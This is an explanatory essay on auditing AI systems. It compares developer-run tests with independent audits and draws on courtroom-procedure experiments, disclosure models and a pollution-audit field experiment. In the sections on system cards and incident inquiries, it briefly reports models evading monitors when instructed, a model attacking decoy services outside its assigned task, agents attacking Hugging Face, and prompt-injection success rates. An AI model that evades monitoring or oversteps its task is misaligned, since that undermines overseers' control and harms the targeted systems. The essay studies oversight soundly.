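# Independent auditing of AI systems compared with tests chosen by their developers

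## What an AI audit is, and who chooses the questions

In an AI audit, someone gathers evidence and reports on whether an AI system, or the company that builds it, does what the company claims or what a standard requires. *Assessing AI* (Bogen, 2025), a survey for the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, found that people often use "auditing", "evaluation", "red-teaming" and "assurance" interchangeably. The main distinction is between an *independent audit*, in which a party outside the developer chooses its own questions and reaches its own conclusions, and a *developer-selected evaluation*, in which the developer chooses the test's subject, method, timing or reporting, even if an outsider runs it.

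Independent audits of the most capable models are rare. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the field as of December 2025 and found that no auditing yet met its demanding definition, which requires rigorous outside checks of a developer's safety claims with deep access to non-public information. Outsiders did test models, but usually with the access of an ordinary user or under confidential contracts.

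### How a developer tests a model before release

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, a model released in July, describes testing that starts while the model is still in training. Engineers save "snapshots" at several points, and staff test some of them. One version, called "helpful-only", has no safeguards. The tests include automated question sets, trials of how much the model helps people with a dangerous task, and red teaming, in which experts try to provoke harmful behaviour. Anthropic then compares the results with thresholds in its own safety policy and decides which protections the release needs.

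Developers publish such results in a system card, released alongside a new model. The system card for Opus 5 is more than 190 pages long and covers hacking, biological weapons, honesty, child safety and many other topics. Anthropic ran most of the evaluations itself, and outside testers, including the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), ran the rest.

These documents can include findings that reflect poorly on the developer's own model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the new model's written reasoning gives monitors less information than its predecessor's did, and that the model can sometimes evade monitors when told to. Nineteen days after publication, OpenAI corrected a set of health scores because it had misconfigured the evaluation. But the cards vary widely. Brundage and colleagues found that developers often leave out details of method and sometimes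 do not name the outside evaluators they used.

The developer also decides what counts as a bad result. Anthropic's policy has a threshold called CB-2, for help with novel chemical or biological weapons. A model crosses it only if it can replace the few world-leading specialists a well-resourced team would otherwise have to recruit. Anthropic both wrote that definition and judged that Opus 5 falls short of it. This is an example of *developer framing*, the developer's influence on a result through its choice of scope, definitions, comparisons and threat models (accounts of who might do harm, and how). The judgement may well be right, and where Anthropic was unsure about a lower threshold, it applied the stricter protections. But a reader who would set the CB-2 threshold lower could accept every number in the card and still conclude that Opus 5 crosses it.

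An outside evaluator does some of the same work with its own materials. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models know about dangerous biology, asks developers for a version close to the one they will release and another without safety training. It keeps some of its question sets private to check whether a model does suspiciously better on the ones others have seen. SecureBio had access to two pre-release versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 from 2 to 9 April 2026, with the biological content filter switched off. It found that the model outscored every human expert on its knowledge tests.

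### Five choices inside the word "independent"

OpenAI's card for Astra includes a test by Gray Swan, a firm that attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses. Gray Swan used 1,810 attacks from its own collection, each of which hides an instruction in material that the model reads while doing a task. With 15 attempts per scenario, the estimated success rate was 8.5% against Astra and 27.0% against the previous model. Although an outside firm supplied the attacks and did the testing, this is a developer-selected evaluation because OpenAI reported the result in its own document. That doesn't mean the figures are wrong. But "independent" can refer to who picked the auditor, who paid, who set the scope, who controlled access or who controlled publication, and a reader needs to know all of these to judge how far to rely on the figures.

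*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) addresses who picks the auditor. It sorts auditors into four types, drawing on a study of nine oversight regimes in high-risk industries, mostly in the United States.

| Auditor | Pressure on its judgement | Resources | Competence | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public body | Public scrutiny | Inflexible | Grows if the public cares about the risk | Security clearances and legal mandates |
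| Publicly appointed firm | Good work wins the next appointment | Inflexible tendering | Specialised experts | Depends on security clearance |
| Firm that the audited company selects | Leniency wins the next contract | Flexible supply of firms | Specialised experts | Depends on security clearance |
| Internal team | The company's private interests | Directly available | Knows the product | Internal |

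The types are idealised. Stein and colleagues point out that many publicly appointed auditors have conflicts of interest in practice, for instance because they also sell consulting. Their study describes who audits in each industry but does not measure who does it best. It separates an audit into three stages: developing the method, collecting the evidence and judging it. In US aviation, public bodies are heavily involved in all three. For radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and the public body only judges the auditors.

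Payment is separate from selection, and companies can compensate auditors with things other than money. SecureBio asks some companies to cover its costs, takes nothing from others, and refuses any funding that depends on the results. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do on their own, takes no payment from AI companies, but it gets access to unreleased models and some free computing power. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, METR disclosed that this gives it a reason to keep relations cordial.

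*Scope* means the systems, dates, questions and risks that an evaluation covers. Bogen describes a range from exploring whatever harm a system might cause to measuring one harm against one benchmark. Narrow tests are easier to act on because it is clear when a company has failed one, but only broad tests are likely to find a problem that nobody had listed.

The developer can affect an audit's scope by controlling access, even without changing the list of questions. For Astra, OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days, although AEF-1, the standard SecureBio follows, states that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. SecureBio reduced its assessment to fit the five days, but NPR reported that it got only four. Government bodies are not guaranteed access either. Ticong (2026) reported in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* that Anthropic had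 declined to let AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release, less than two months after publishing AISI's results on Opus 5. An auditor has *investigative powers* if a law or binding agreement lets it obtain records, systems and interviews that the developer has not offered. An auditor with these powers would not have needed Anthropic's consent.

An evaluator can keep some control over publication even when it has little over the rest of the assessment. SecureBio publishes its own report alongside the developer's. It first shows the company a draft so that the company can identify confidential business information for *redaction* (removal before publication), but the company may not use redaction to hide poor performance. The Astra assessment was therefore independent in its methods and write-up, but it depended on OpenAI for the model and the schedule.

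### What an auditor can see

With *black-box access*, the auditor can send inputs to a system and see only its outputs. This is enough to submit a thousand requests for help with fraud and count the refusals. With *white-box access*, the auditor can inspect the model's weights (the numbers set by training) and its activations (the values it computes as it runs). An auditor might use these to look for internal signs that the model has detected a test, which may not show in its answers. With *outside-the-box access*, the auditor can consult sources beyond the model itself, such as training data, logs, documents and staff. For example, an auditor could read the log of incidents during internal use and then interview the engineers who handled them.

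Brundage and colleagues found that most outside evaluators get only black-box access. Some government institutes have also had access to a model's written reasoning and the developer's internal documents. Researchers have begun to test experimentally how much each kind of access adds to what an auditor finds.

The kind of access also determines whether an auditor can examine a company or only its model. OpenAI reports that it monitors all of Astra's tool-using work inside the company, and that the monitoring system pages people who can stop a task. An auditor could not confirm this by questioning Astra, and would need to see the alert records and ask the people on call what they did when paged. Stein and colleagues separate model audits from governance audits, which examine how a company manages risk, and security audits, which examine how well it guards its systems and data.

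A good model in a badly run company can still do harm, even before any customer uses it, so Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole organisation. NTIA's *Independent Evaluations* (2024), part of a report by the US government's telecommunications agency, illustrates the questions they might ask, such as whether the system is fit for its actual use, whether the training data is good enough, and whether someone with real authority who did not build the system reviews it. AI evaluators mostly examine the model, and Brundage and colleagues found comparatively little attention to governance and safety culture.

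### What 300 clean tests establish

Suppose a tester checks 300 uses of a model, drawn at random from everything people do with it, and finds no failures. If the model failed in 1% of uses, the probability of this result would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 0.05, and it would be lower still at any higher failure rate. The tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%. In general, if n tests find no failures, solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 for the failure rate p gives an upper bound of roughly 3/n, so 3,000 tests without a failure would lower the bound to about 0.1%.

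All of this assumes that the tests are drawn at random from the model's use. In an invented example, short questions make up 95% of a model's use, and it never fails on them. The other 5% consists of long tasks in which the model operates a computer by itself, and it fails 30% of those, so its overall failure rate is 1.5%. A developer that tests only short questions will never see a failure. After 30,000 passes, its calculated upper bound on the failure rate will be 0.01%, but the true rate will still be 1.5%. Someone who draws 300 uses at random from the full range has a 99% chance of seeing at least one failure, and someone who suspects the long tasks and runs just ten of them has a 97% chance.

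Developers' own tests can check whether a model stays within its assigned task. OpenAI gave Astra some very hard hacking exercises and planted decoy targets nearby, outside the task. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, mounted a substantial attack on the decoys in 55.4% of runs, and Astra did so in none. OpenAI cautions that this result comes from two planted services in one unusual kind of exercise and does not establish that Astra would respect every boundary elsewhere. OpenAI also builds some of its test sets from real conversations that its existing models handled badly, so the error rates are higher than in ordinary use. This is a sensible way to look for failures of a familiar type, but it is less likely to reveal a type that nobody at the company has noticed. For finding those, an outsider's questions are more useful than a larger number of the developer's own.

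### Insiders and outsiders

The case for developer-run tests is practical. Employees know how the system works and already have access to it. They can test a snapshot during training and change the model in response, while an outsider may get a few days just before launch. Secrecy also matters, because the details of a test about weapons could help someone build one. In 2024 NTIA judged internal evaluation more mature than external evaluation. It also reported an industry warning that companies will examine themselves less thoroughly if they must publish their self-assessments.

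But a company that tests its own systems has a plain conflict of interest. It writes its own tests and grades itself, as the evaluator Rumman Chowdhury puts it in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*. Brundage and colleagues add that safety teams are pressed to narrow tests or sign off early so that a launch can go ahead, and that close-knit teams talk themselves out of doubts. They also cite government testers in Britain and the United States who found problems before release that the developers then fixed. Developers concede part of the point. The *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025), from the industry's own Frontier Model Forum, says outside assessments add independence of method and extra expertise.

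The two cases are compatible because they concern different failures. Insiders are better placed to measure a risk they already know about. Outsiders are useful when they can ask about something else, and an outside firm loses most of that advantage if it runs the developer's list of questions. Outsiders also have interests of their own, and the field is so small that many of them have worked with the people they assess. Legal systems have long had to establish facts through people with a stake in the outcome. One answer is the *adversarial model*, in which opposed parties each build a case and a neutral party decides. The other is the *inquisitorial model*, in which one neutral investigator seeks evidence on all sides.

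## Opposed advocates or one neutral investigator

Defenders of the adversarial model often argue that it uncovers more facts. If each side has an advocate who wants to win, somebody always has a motive to look for more evidence, whereas a neutral investigator may settle on a theory early and stop. Psychologists began testing this claim in laboratories in the 1970s, and economists later built formal models of it. They found that neither procedure is always better, and that much depends on what each party knows at the start.

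### Law students as lawyers

Thibaut, Walker and Lind, in *Adversary Presentation and Bias in Legal Decision Making* (1972), tested whether the way evidence is presented affects a decision-maker's bias. Their subjects judged whether a man who had stabbed his attacker had acted lawfully. Some had first read about other cases that led them to expect such conduct to be unlawful. All the subjects then heard the facts from either two opposed lawyers or one neutral lawyer. The expectation influenced the verdict less when two opposed lawyers presented the facts. But the neutral lawyer only passed evidence on, so the experiment did not test how best to find it.

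Lind, Thibaut and Walker (1973) studied how lawyers search for evidence in *Discovery and Presentation of Evidence in Adversary and Nonadversary Proceedings*. They asked 104 first-year law students to act as lawyers in a similar stabbing case. Each student had five chances to buy facts with points, and each new fact cost more than the last, much as later discoveries take a real lawyer more effort. The student then chose which facts to pass to the judge. Half the students were advocates, who believed they would earn more if their client won. The other half were told to help the judge reach a fair and accurate decision. The experimenters also varied what each student believed about the opposing lawyer's role, and whether 25%, 50% or 75% of the facts on sale favoured the student's side.

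Advocates searched harder than neutral lawyers only when the evidence was going against them, since an advocate who is winning has little reason to keep buying facts. When 25% of the facts were in their favour, advocates bought about 26 facts on average, while neutral lawyers bought about 20. When the evidence was balanced or favourable, the experimenters found no significant difference between the two groups.

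Neutral lawyers gave the judge roughly the same mix of evidence they had found, while advocates held back nearly everything that hurt their client. The experimenters then paired students to see what a judge would have received from both lawyers together.

| Pair of lawyers | Mixture of facts found | Mixture the judge received |
|---|---|---|
| Two neutral lawyers | 50–50 | about 50–50 |
| Two neutral lawyers | 25–75 | about 25–75 |
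| Two opposed advocates | 50–50 | about 50–50 |
| Two opposed advocates | 25–75 | about 36–64 |
| One advocate, one neutral lawyer | 50–50 | 60–40 |
| One advocate, one neutral lawyer | 25–75 | about 33–67 |
| One advocate, one neutral lawyer | 75–25 | 88–12 |

In the last three rows, the first number is the share that favours the advocate's client. Two opposed advocates made a lopsided case look closer than it was, because the losing side had searched harder. Lind and colleagues point out that if the early facts were an unlucky sample, the extra searching corrects an error that two neutral lawyers would have passed on to the judge. But if the early facts were representative, the advocates mislead the judge about how strong the better case is. An advocate facing a neutral lawyer shifted the evidence towards the client every time, whichever side was stronger.

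No arrangement reliably put more separate facts before the judge than the others, and the average was between 18 and about 20 for every kind of pair. The experiment therefore gives little support to the general claim that advocates uncover more, though it supports a narrower claim about people who are losing.

*An Experimental Comparison of Adversarial Versus Inquisitorial Procedural Regimes* (Block, Parker and colleagues, 2000) compared how often each procedure revealed a damaging fact that one litigant wanted to hide. When only that litigant knew anything about the fact, the opponent didn't know what to ask, and the inquisitorial procedure, in which the judge leads the questioning, revealed more. The adversarial procedure did better when the opponent had some information that pointed to the hidden fact.

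These experiments are small and use invented cases, and a student buying facts from a list is doing something very different from a detective's work. Crombag (2003), in *Adversarial or Inquisitorial*, reports that experimental subjects invariably choose adversarial procedures, whatever system they grew up with. That preference may be a good reason for a court to use adversarial procedures, but it is weak evidence that they get the facts right.

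### How a sceptical judge reads silence

*Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) showed that a well-informed and strategically sophisticated decision-maker can sometimes get all the relevant information from one interested party, without hearing from an opponent.

Suppose a developer has measured how often its model gives dangerous help, and the rate is equally likely to be 1%, 2%, 3%, 4% or 5%. The developer can publish the result or stay silent, but it cannot forge one. A regulator will impose stricter restrictions the higher it believes the rate is, and the developer wants light ones. If the regulator assumes that a silent developer has the average rate of 3%, a developer with 1% or 2% will publish. The regulator will then expect a silent developer to have 3%, 4% or 5%, an average of 4%, so a developer with 3% will publish too. That leaves 4% and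 5%, an average of 4.5%, so a developer with 4% also has a reason to publish. Only a developer with 5% gains nothing by publishing, so the regulator can infer that a silent developer's rate is 5%.

The reasoning fails if the regulator is naive, doesn't know that the measurement exists, or misunderstands what the developer wants. Milgrom and Roberts found that adding a competing party does not generally solve this problem, although it can help when the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed.

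Real people do seem to be too trusting. In a laboratory game reported in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021), senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about undisclosed information unless they got repeated feedback. The senders predicted this fairly accurately, and those who expected trusting receivers withheld more.

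Disclosure also costs something, even for an honest party. *Strategic Communication with Reporting Costs* (Emons and Fluet, 2016) models two informed parties who each pay to prove the truth to a judge. Suppose the truth is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. Party A wants the judge to choose a low number, and party B wants a high one. Proving the truth costs either party the equivalent of a 0.1 shift in the decision. If the judge will choose 0.5 when she hears nothing, A proves the truth only when it is below 0.4, and B only when it is above 0.6. Values in between stay hidden because neither party would gain enough by proving them.

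The judge can change this by refusing to hear B. In the same example, A would then stay silent only when the truth was above 0.8, and the judge would choose 0.9 if A stayed silent. The hidden range is as wide as before, but it has moved to one end. If middling values are much more common than extreme ones, the truth will be hidden from the judge less often. Emons and Fluet therefore find that a judge can sometimes do better by hearing one party and putting the whole burden of proof on it.

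### Who should lose when nobody can prove anything

Shin (1998), in *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration*, considered what an arbitrator should do when the evidence is inconclusive. He compared an arbitrator who investigates alone with one who hears two opposed parties. Although the lone arbitrator is, on average, as well informed as the parties, the adversarial procedure is strictly better, because an arbitrator who hears both sides can learn something from a party's failure to prove its case.

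In a simplified example, two parties disagree about a fact, and each is equally likely to be right. Party A has an 80% chance of holding decisive evidence and party B has a 20% chance. Each reveals the evidence if it helps and hides it if it doesn't. If neither produces any, the arbitrator should rule for B, because A would probably have had proof if A were right. She errs only when A is right but has no evidence, which has a probability of ½ × 20%, or 10%.

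An investigator with the average of the two parties' chances, 50%, finds the answer half the time. Otherwise she guesses, and half her guesses are wrong, so she errs in 25% of cases. If A's chance rises to 90% and B's falls to 10%, the average is still 50% and she still errs in 25% of cases, but the arbitrator who listens to the parties now errs in only 5%. In an earlier version of the paper, Shin attributed this advantage to increasing returns from improving one party's information, and found nothing comparable for improving the investigator's.

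Shin's result requires an arbitrator who knows which party is better informed and draws the right conclusion. Block and Parker (2000), in *Some Experimental Evidence on Decision Making*, tested whether people do this when the decisive facts stay hidden, and found that their decision-makers did not follow the reasoning in Shin's model. Those in the adversarial procedure were more inclined to split the money at stake equally than those in the inquisitorial one. An equal split ignores the information in a party's silence and rewards a party for hiding a weak case. An institution that wants to benefit from Shin's result should probably write the burden of proof into its rules in advance, so that nobody has to work it out during a case.

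### Paying one investigator for a result

A single neutral investigator also needs a reason to look for evidence on both sides. In *Advocates*, Dewatripont and Tirole (1999) studied the case where nobody can observe how hard an investigator searches and the investigator's reward depends on the final decision.

A ministry, for example, might raise a speed limit, lower it or leave it alone. There is a 30% chance that good evidence exists for raising it and, independently, a 30% chance that good evidence exists for lowering it. If both exist, or neither, the ministry should leave the limit alone. Looking for each kind of evidence costs $10,000 and finds it if it exists. An investigator could collect a bonus for leaving the limit alone by doing nothing, so the ministry pays a bonus only when it decides to change the limit.

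An investigator who looks on both sides will find both kinds of evidence 9% of the time (0.3 × 0.3). Reporting both leads to no change and no bonus, so the investigator hides one of them to get the bonus, and the ministry makes a change it shouldn't. An investigator who works through the questions one at a time doesn't need to hide anything, and can get the bonus by stopping after finding evidence on one side.

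This arrangement would be expensive even with an honest investigator. An honest investigator who commissions both searches at the outset earns the bonus when exactly one succeeds, which has a probability of 42% (2 × 0.3 × 0.7). With only one search, the probability is 30%. The other search adds just 12 percentage points, so the bonus has to be at least $83,333 to cover that search's $10,000 cost. At that minimum, the ministry would pay $35,000 on average for work that costs $20,000.

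The alternative is to hire two advocates and pay each only if the decision goes their way. Each wins when there is evidence for their side and none for the other, which has a probability of 0.3 × 0.7, or 21%. A bonus of about $47,600 covers each advocate's search, and the ministry pays $20,000 on average in total. If there is evidence for both sides, each advocate presents their own and the ministry correctly does nothing. Both advocates are completely biased, but neither benefits from hiding evidence that the other is looking for.

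The argument weakens if pay doesn't depend on the decision. An investigator on a fixed salary has no financial reason to hide evidence, but also none to search hard. But money isn't the only reward. Researchers who build a reputation on striking findings have an incentive similar to the bonus in this example, as do company evaluators whose colleagues are waiting to launch.

Partisan evidence can also mislead for a purely statistical reason. Kobayashi and Froeb (2000), in *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes*, modelled an adversarial court that relies on the most favourable piece of evidence from each side, and an inquisitorial one that takes the average of a sample. Suppose an AI model fails 2% of the time in nine kinds of task and 12% in a tenth. The midpoint of the two extremes is 7%, but the average is 3%. If people do all ten kinds of task equally often, the average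 is the better guide to ordinary use, but anyone who works on the tenth would rather know about the 12%. Kobayashi and Froeb found that neither procedure is always more accurate.

### An investigator that invites the manufacturer

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is an example of the inquisitorial model. It investigates aviation accidents and serious accidents in other kinds of transport, and it is a federal agency separate from the regulators that write transport rules. The board can send investigators to the scene, inspect and test wreckage, demand records, and compel witnesses to testify. Its staff collect the evidence, and its members vote on a probable cause. The board can recommend changes but cannot order them. US law also keeps its conclusions out of lawsuits for damages, so the parties have less reason to treat the investigation as preparation for a trial.

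The NTSB can name organisations as "parties" to an investigation if their staff or products were involved and they can supply technical knowledge. In an air accident these usually include the aircraft's manufacturer, the airline and often the pilots' union. The regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration, takes part by law. Specialists from the parties join working groups under an NTSB investigator and help to establish the facts. The board does not admit lawyers or insurers as party representatives, and its own staff write the analysis. The parties can submit proposed findings before the board votes.

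Letting the manufacturer take part is risky because it might steer the investigators away from its own mistakes. But nobody else knows the aircraft as well, and the other parties have reasons to object if it tries. An airline doesn't want to be blamed for a bad design, and a union doesn't want its pilots blamed for bad maintenance. The NTSB therefore gets some of the benefits of opposed advocates while keeping control of the questions. In the students' experiment, the evidence shifted consistently towards one side when a single advocate faced a neutral lawyer. Including several parties with conflicting interests offers some protection against that.

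The investigation of Alaska Airlines Flight 1282 shows the board's reach and limits. In January 2024 a panel filling an unused door opening blew out of a Boeing 737 in flight. Investigators established that Boeing's workers had opened the panel during a repair at the factory and closed it without refitting four bolts. Boeing had no record of the removal, so the investigators relied partly on a photograph that employees had exchanged in a text message, which showed the panel without the bolts. When Boeing later gave reporters details of the investigation without permission, the board cut off its access to investigative information but let it remain a party to the investigation. An agency can only threaten to cut off a company's access if it can get the evidence without the company's goodwill.

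### Advocates and investigators in AI

A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A developer that writes one becomes an advocate, because it has a product to release and decides which claims to make and which tests to cite. The developer also bears the burden of proof, which fits the logic of Shin's model because the developer nearly always knows more about its system than anyone else. If the case leaves an important question open, the reviewer should count that against the developer.

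Taking a side may also affect what the writers believe. *The Adversarial Bias* (2025), an article in the *Annual Review of Law and Social Science*, suggests that people who play an adversarial role tend to read the evidence in their own side's favour. If the same is true of engineers, even a careful, honest safety team may become more convinced of its case than it should be when its job is to argue for release.

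A red team argues the other side by finding attacks that work. The adversarial model also requires a neutral judge, and most AI testing lacks one. For example, Anthropic was its own judge on the CB-2 weapons threshold. A red team that reports to the developer can strengthen or weaken the case for release, but the developer still makes the decision.

Many outside evaluators see themselves as neutral and report both strengths and weaknesses. When the developer is arguing for its product, they resemble the neutral lawyer paired with an advocate, and the judge in that experiment received evidence tilted towards the advocate's client. The experiment used law students, so the size of the tilt in AI can't be inferred from it. But the cause would be the same, because only one side selects its evidence. A team explicitly assigned to prove the model unsafe would correct for this better than another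 even-handed report.

Incident investigations are closer to the inquisitorial model. The nearest AI equivalent so far is METR and Redwood Research's inquiry into the attack by OpenAI's agents on the software platform Hugging Face. METR and Redwood Research are nonprofits without statutory powers.

In notes on third-party risk assessment posted on the forum LessWrong, Buck Shlegeris, who heads Redwood, distinguishes generating facts from analysing evidence, two jobs that people often call by the same name. A firm that tries to break into a developer's computers generates a fact about their security. METR analysed evidence when it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that its models would sabotage its work. Shlegeris thinks the skills are so different that one organisation may have little to gain from doing both, and he finds it odd that *Frontier AI Auditing* and other widely cited papers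 conflate the two.

In adversarial courts, the parties produce the facts and the judge weighs them. An inquisitor does both, and so risks searching only for evidence that fits a conclusion she has already reached. Shlegeris suspects that outsiders should generate only a fairly small share of the facts in an AI risk assessment, with the company reporting the rest. If so, the analyst will mainly have to decide how to treat facts from an interested party.

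He also asks whether an assessor should give a developer a bad score for withholding access, or make a best guess. A best guess lets a company that is doing worse than people expect avoid a bad score by staying quiet. But if the assessor assumes the worst, readers can't take the scores at face value, and companies can dismiss them. AI Lab Watch, a project that scored AI developers on safety, at first rated Google poorly on security because Google had disclosed little. According to Shlegeris, this made the ratings less credible to some people at Google DeepMind.

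In the formal models, silence counts heavily against a company that almost certainly has the evidence and could share it with little harm to itself. Google must have detailed records of its own security, but publishing them could help an attacker, so its silence was ambiguous. An assessor could offer to inspect the records in private, which would remove most of that risk. A refusal would then be much more informative, and a lower score would be easier to defend. The assessor could also publish its best estimate of the company's security separately from the refusal, so that readers can tell a company with poor security from one that wouldn't let anybody inspect it.

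Private inspection creates a different problem, because the public may see only a conclusion based on facts the report doesn't state. Shlegeris calls this "evidence-laundering", though he does not mean it as a criticism. The public then has to trust the assessor instead of the developer.

### Two opposed hypotheses

In *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) represent the contest between developer and auditor as a pair of statistical tests. They note that auditors often check only 10 to 50 cases, choose each one based on the last, and stop when they feel they have seen enough. Ordinary significance tests aren't reliable here, because an auditor who checks the result after every case will eventually get a "significant" failure by luck.

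A null hypothesis is the claim that a test is designed to reject. The *model's null* is that the system has no failure mode, meaning no sufficiently common type of input on which its average score falls below a set threshold. The *auditor's null* is that the auditor's strategy will find a failure mode within a set number of cases and then stay on failing types of input. Rejecting the model's null means the system is not robust, while rejecting the auditor's null means the system has passed this particular audit.

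The auditor tests the model's null hypothesis by placing bets. Suppose the threshold is 83% correct and the auditor suspects that the system manages only 60% on questions about housing. The auditor starts with a stake of 1. Each wrong answer multiplies the stake by 0.40/0.17, or about 2.35, and each right answer multiplies it by 0.60/0.83, or about 0.72. If the system is right exactly 83% of the time, the average multiplier is 0.83 × (0.60/0.83) + 0.17 × (0.40/0.17), which equals 1, so the auditor cannot expect to profit. The chance that the stake ever reaches 20 is then at most 1 in 20, no matter how the auditor picks the questions or when the auditor stops. Four wrong answers in a row would be enough to reach 20, as would six wrong answers out of twelve.

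Testing the auditor's null takes longer because the auditor might still change strategy and find something. Zhou and colleagues prove that no valid test can usefully reject this hypothesis before the budget runs out. After that, a similar bet runs in the opposite direction, and its stake grows when the system does well on the auditor's chosen questions. The audit ends when either stake reaches 20, or inconclusively if the cases run out first.

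The two hypotheses are not exact opposites, because a system can have a serious failure mode and still pass if the auditor looks in the wrong place. They become opposites only in the limit of a very large budget, and only if the auditor's strategy is certain to find a failure mode whenever one exists. In simulations with a planted weakness, auditors who followed a fixed plan often missed it and passed the faulty system. An auditor who already knew where the weakness was could expose it with 15 to 25 cases.

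Zhou and colleagues also tried the method on a language-model system that extracts facts about patients' lives from clinical notes. The system agreed with human readers 88% of the time overall, but its agreement across 28 categories ranged from 58% to 100%. An automated auditor that was not given the categories learned to concentrate on the weak ones, as an advocate for the other side should. The method also makes explicit that the value of a pass depends on how good the auditor was at finding faults, which a developer's announcement of a "passed" audit leaves out.

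### When one side holds all the evidence

Each of these approaches needs a way to obtain information that the better-informed party chooses not to share. Civil courts in the United States have discovery, a stage before trial in which each side can demand documents from the other and question its witnesses. Without it, the opposing lawyer would not know what to ask. A red team with black-box access is only slightly better off, because it can't find out which results the company left out of its safety case.

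A sceptical judge can draw conclusions from a developer's silence only when the judge knows something is missing, such as a score on a test that every other developer reports. If a developer saw something alarming in a training run that nobody outside has heard of, the judge has no visible gap to interpret. A neutral investigator without investigative powers also depends on the company's cooperation, and one with full powers still cannot obtain a log that the company never kept. A duty to keep evidence therefore matters as much as a power to obtain it, as Boeing's missing repair record illustrates.

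Most courtroom evidence concerns events that cannot be repeated, such as a stabbing, but an auditor with access to a model can run it again and produce facts that the developer has never seen. Testing by opposing sides is therefore a promising way to learn what a model does, but it can't reveal what happened during training, what the staff knew or why they approved a release. Answering those questions requires an investigator who can demand records and interviews, a power that some new laws are beginning to provide.

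## A field experiment on who picks and pays the auditor

An investigator with full access to the evidence may still have a reason to misreport it, especially if the company under examination chose and pays the investigator. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, four economists (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested how much this matters with working auditors in Gujarat, India. They compared industrial plants that kept hiring their own pollution auditors with plants that had to accept auditors whom the researchers assigned, paid and checked.

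### Audits that nobody trusted

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit to the state's regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. Each plant in the study hired a private firm, whose staff visited three times a year to measure a fixed list of pollutants. To guard against conflicts of interest, the rules required audit teams to have technical qualifications and renew their certificates every two years, barred firms from auditing the same plant for more than three years running, and allowed the regulator to strike off a firm that filed false reports.

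Regulators, auditors and plants all told the researchers that the audit results were unreliable. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, but a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common kind of plant in the study, cost about 40,000. At those prices, many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements. The regulator thought the reports were too inaccurate to use and gave them only a token review.

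### Random assignment and surprise visits

The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, Gujarat's two largest cities, in 2009 and 2010. The researchers randomly assigned 233 plants to the treatment group and left the other 240 under the old rules as controls. In the treatment group, they chose an auditor for each plant at random and paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool.

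The researchers also arranged "backchecks", in which staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, measuring the same pollutants at the same points in the plant, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew the odds of a backcheck but got no warning of one. If each visit had a separate 20% chance of a backcheck, an auditor who invented the results of ten visits would have an 89% chance of facing at least one (1 − 0.8¹⁰). In the second year the researchers tied pay to accuracy. The half of auditors whose figures came closest to the backchecks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

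The researchers also used the backchecks to measure true emissions. Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made surprise visits to a sample of control plants, and the researchers did not share those results with the regulator. About six months after the last audits, a separate survey measured pollution in both groups, including at plants that had never submitted an audit. Around 30% of plants failed to submit one in a given year, and the worst polluters may have been among them.

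### Readings just below the limit

The clearest evidence of false reporting concerns particulate matter, the fine dust and droplets that leave a factory's chimney. The legal limit was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. In the control group, auditors reported that 73% of plants had readings between 75% and 100% of the limit, but the backchecks found only 19% in that range. Auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit, while the backchecks found that 59% did.

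The auditors' readings bunched just below the limit, but the backchecks didn't. If plants had cleaned up just enough to comply, or if the regulator had set the limit at a level that most of them could meet, the backchecks would have bunched there too, so neither innocent explanation fits. Auditors also reported fewer very low readings than the backchecks found, perhaps because writing down a figure just inside the limit took less work than measuring and documenting an excellent one.

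In the treatment group, auditors placed 39% of plants in the band, compared with 14% in the backchecks, so some false reporting continued. Across all eight pollutants in the analysis, the share of readings within the limit was 29 percentage points higher in control auditors' reports than in the backchecks. The new system cut that gap to about 5 points, a fall of roughly 80%.

In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked in both groups at once. Duflo and colleagues compared each firm with itself over the two years and found that it was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant when it worked under the new rules. Better auditors joining the treatment group therefore can't explain the difference. The firms had the same skills and equipment in both groups, but plants in the treatment group couldn't reward them for a good result.

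### Cleaner plants, but little more compliance

Pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the treatment group (a standard deviation measures how widely the readings vary). *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013), a separate report on the project by Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, gives figures for biochemical oxygen demand, a measure of organic pollution in water. It averaged about 300 milligrams per litre at control plants and about half that at treatment plants. The change in air pollution was small and not statistically significant.

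A few very dirty control plants account for part of the overall result. Capping the most extreme 1% of readings lowers the estimate to 0.11 standard deviations. Duflo and colleagues think those readings were genuine, since the plants had a record of violations.

The share of readings within the legal limit hardly moved, from 57% to 60%, which could be chance. Most of the improvement came from the worst polluters, perhaps because they were the most likely to be punished if an auditor reported honestly. The regulator threatened closure or cut off power in fewer than 10% of cases where a plant exceeded the limit by less than half, but in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit.

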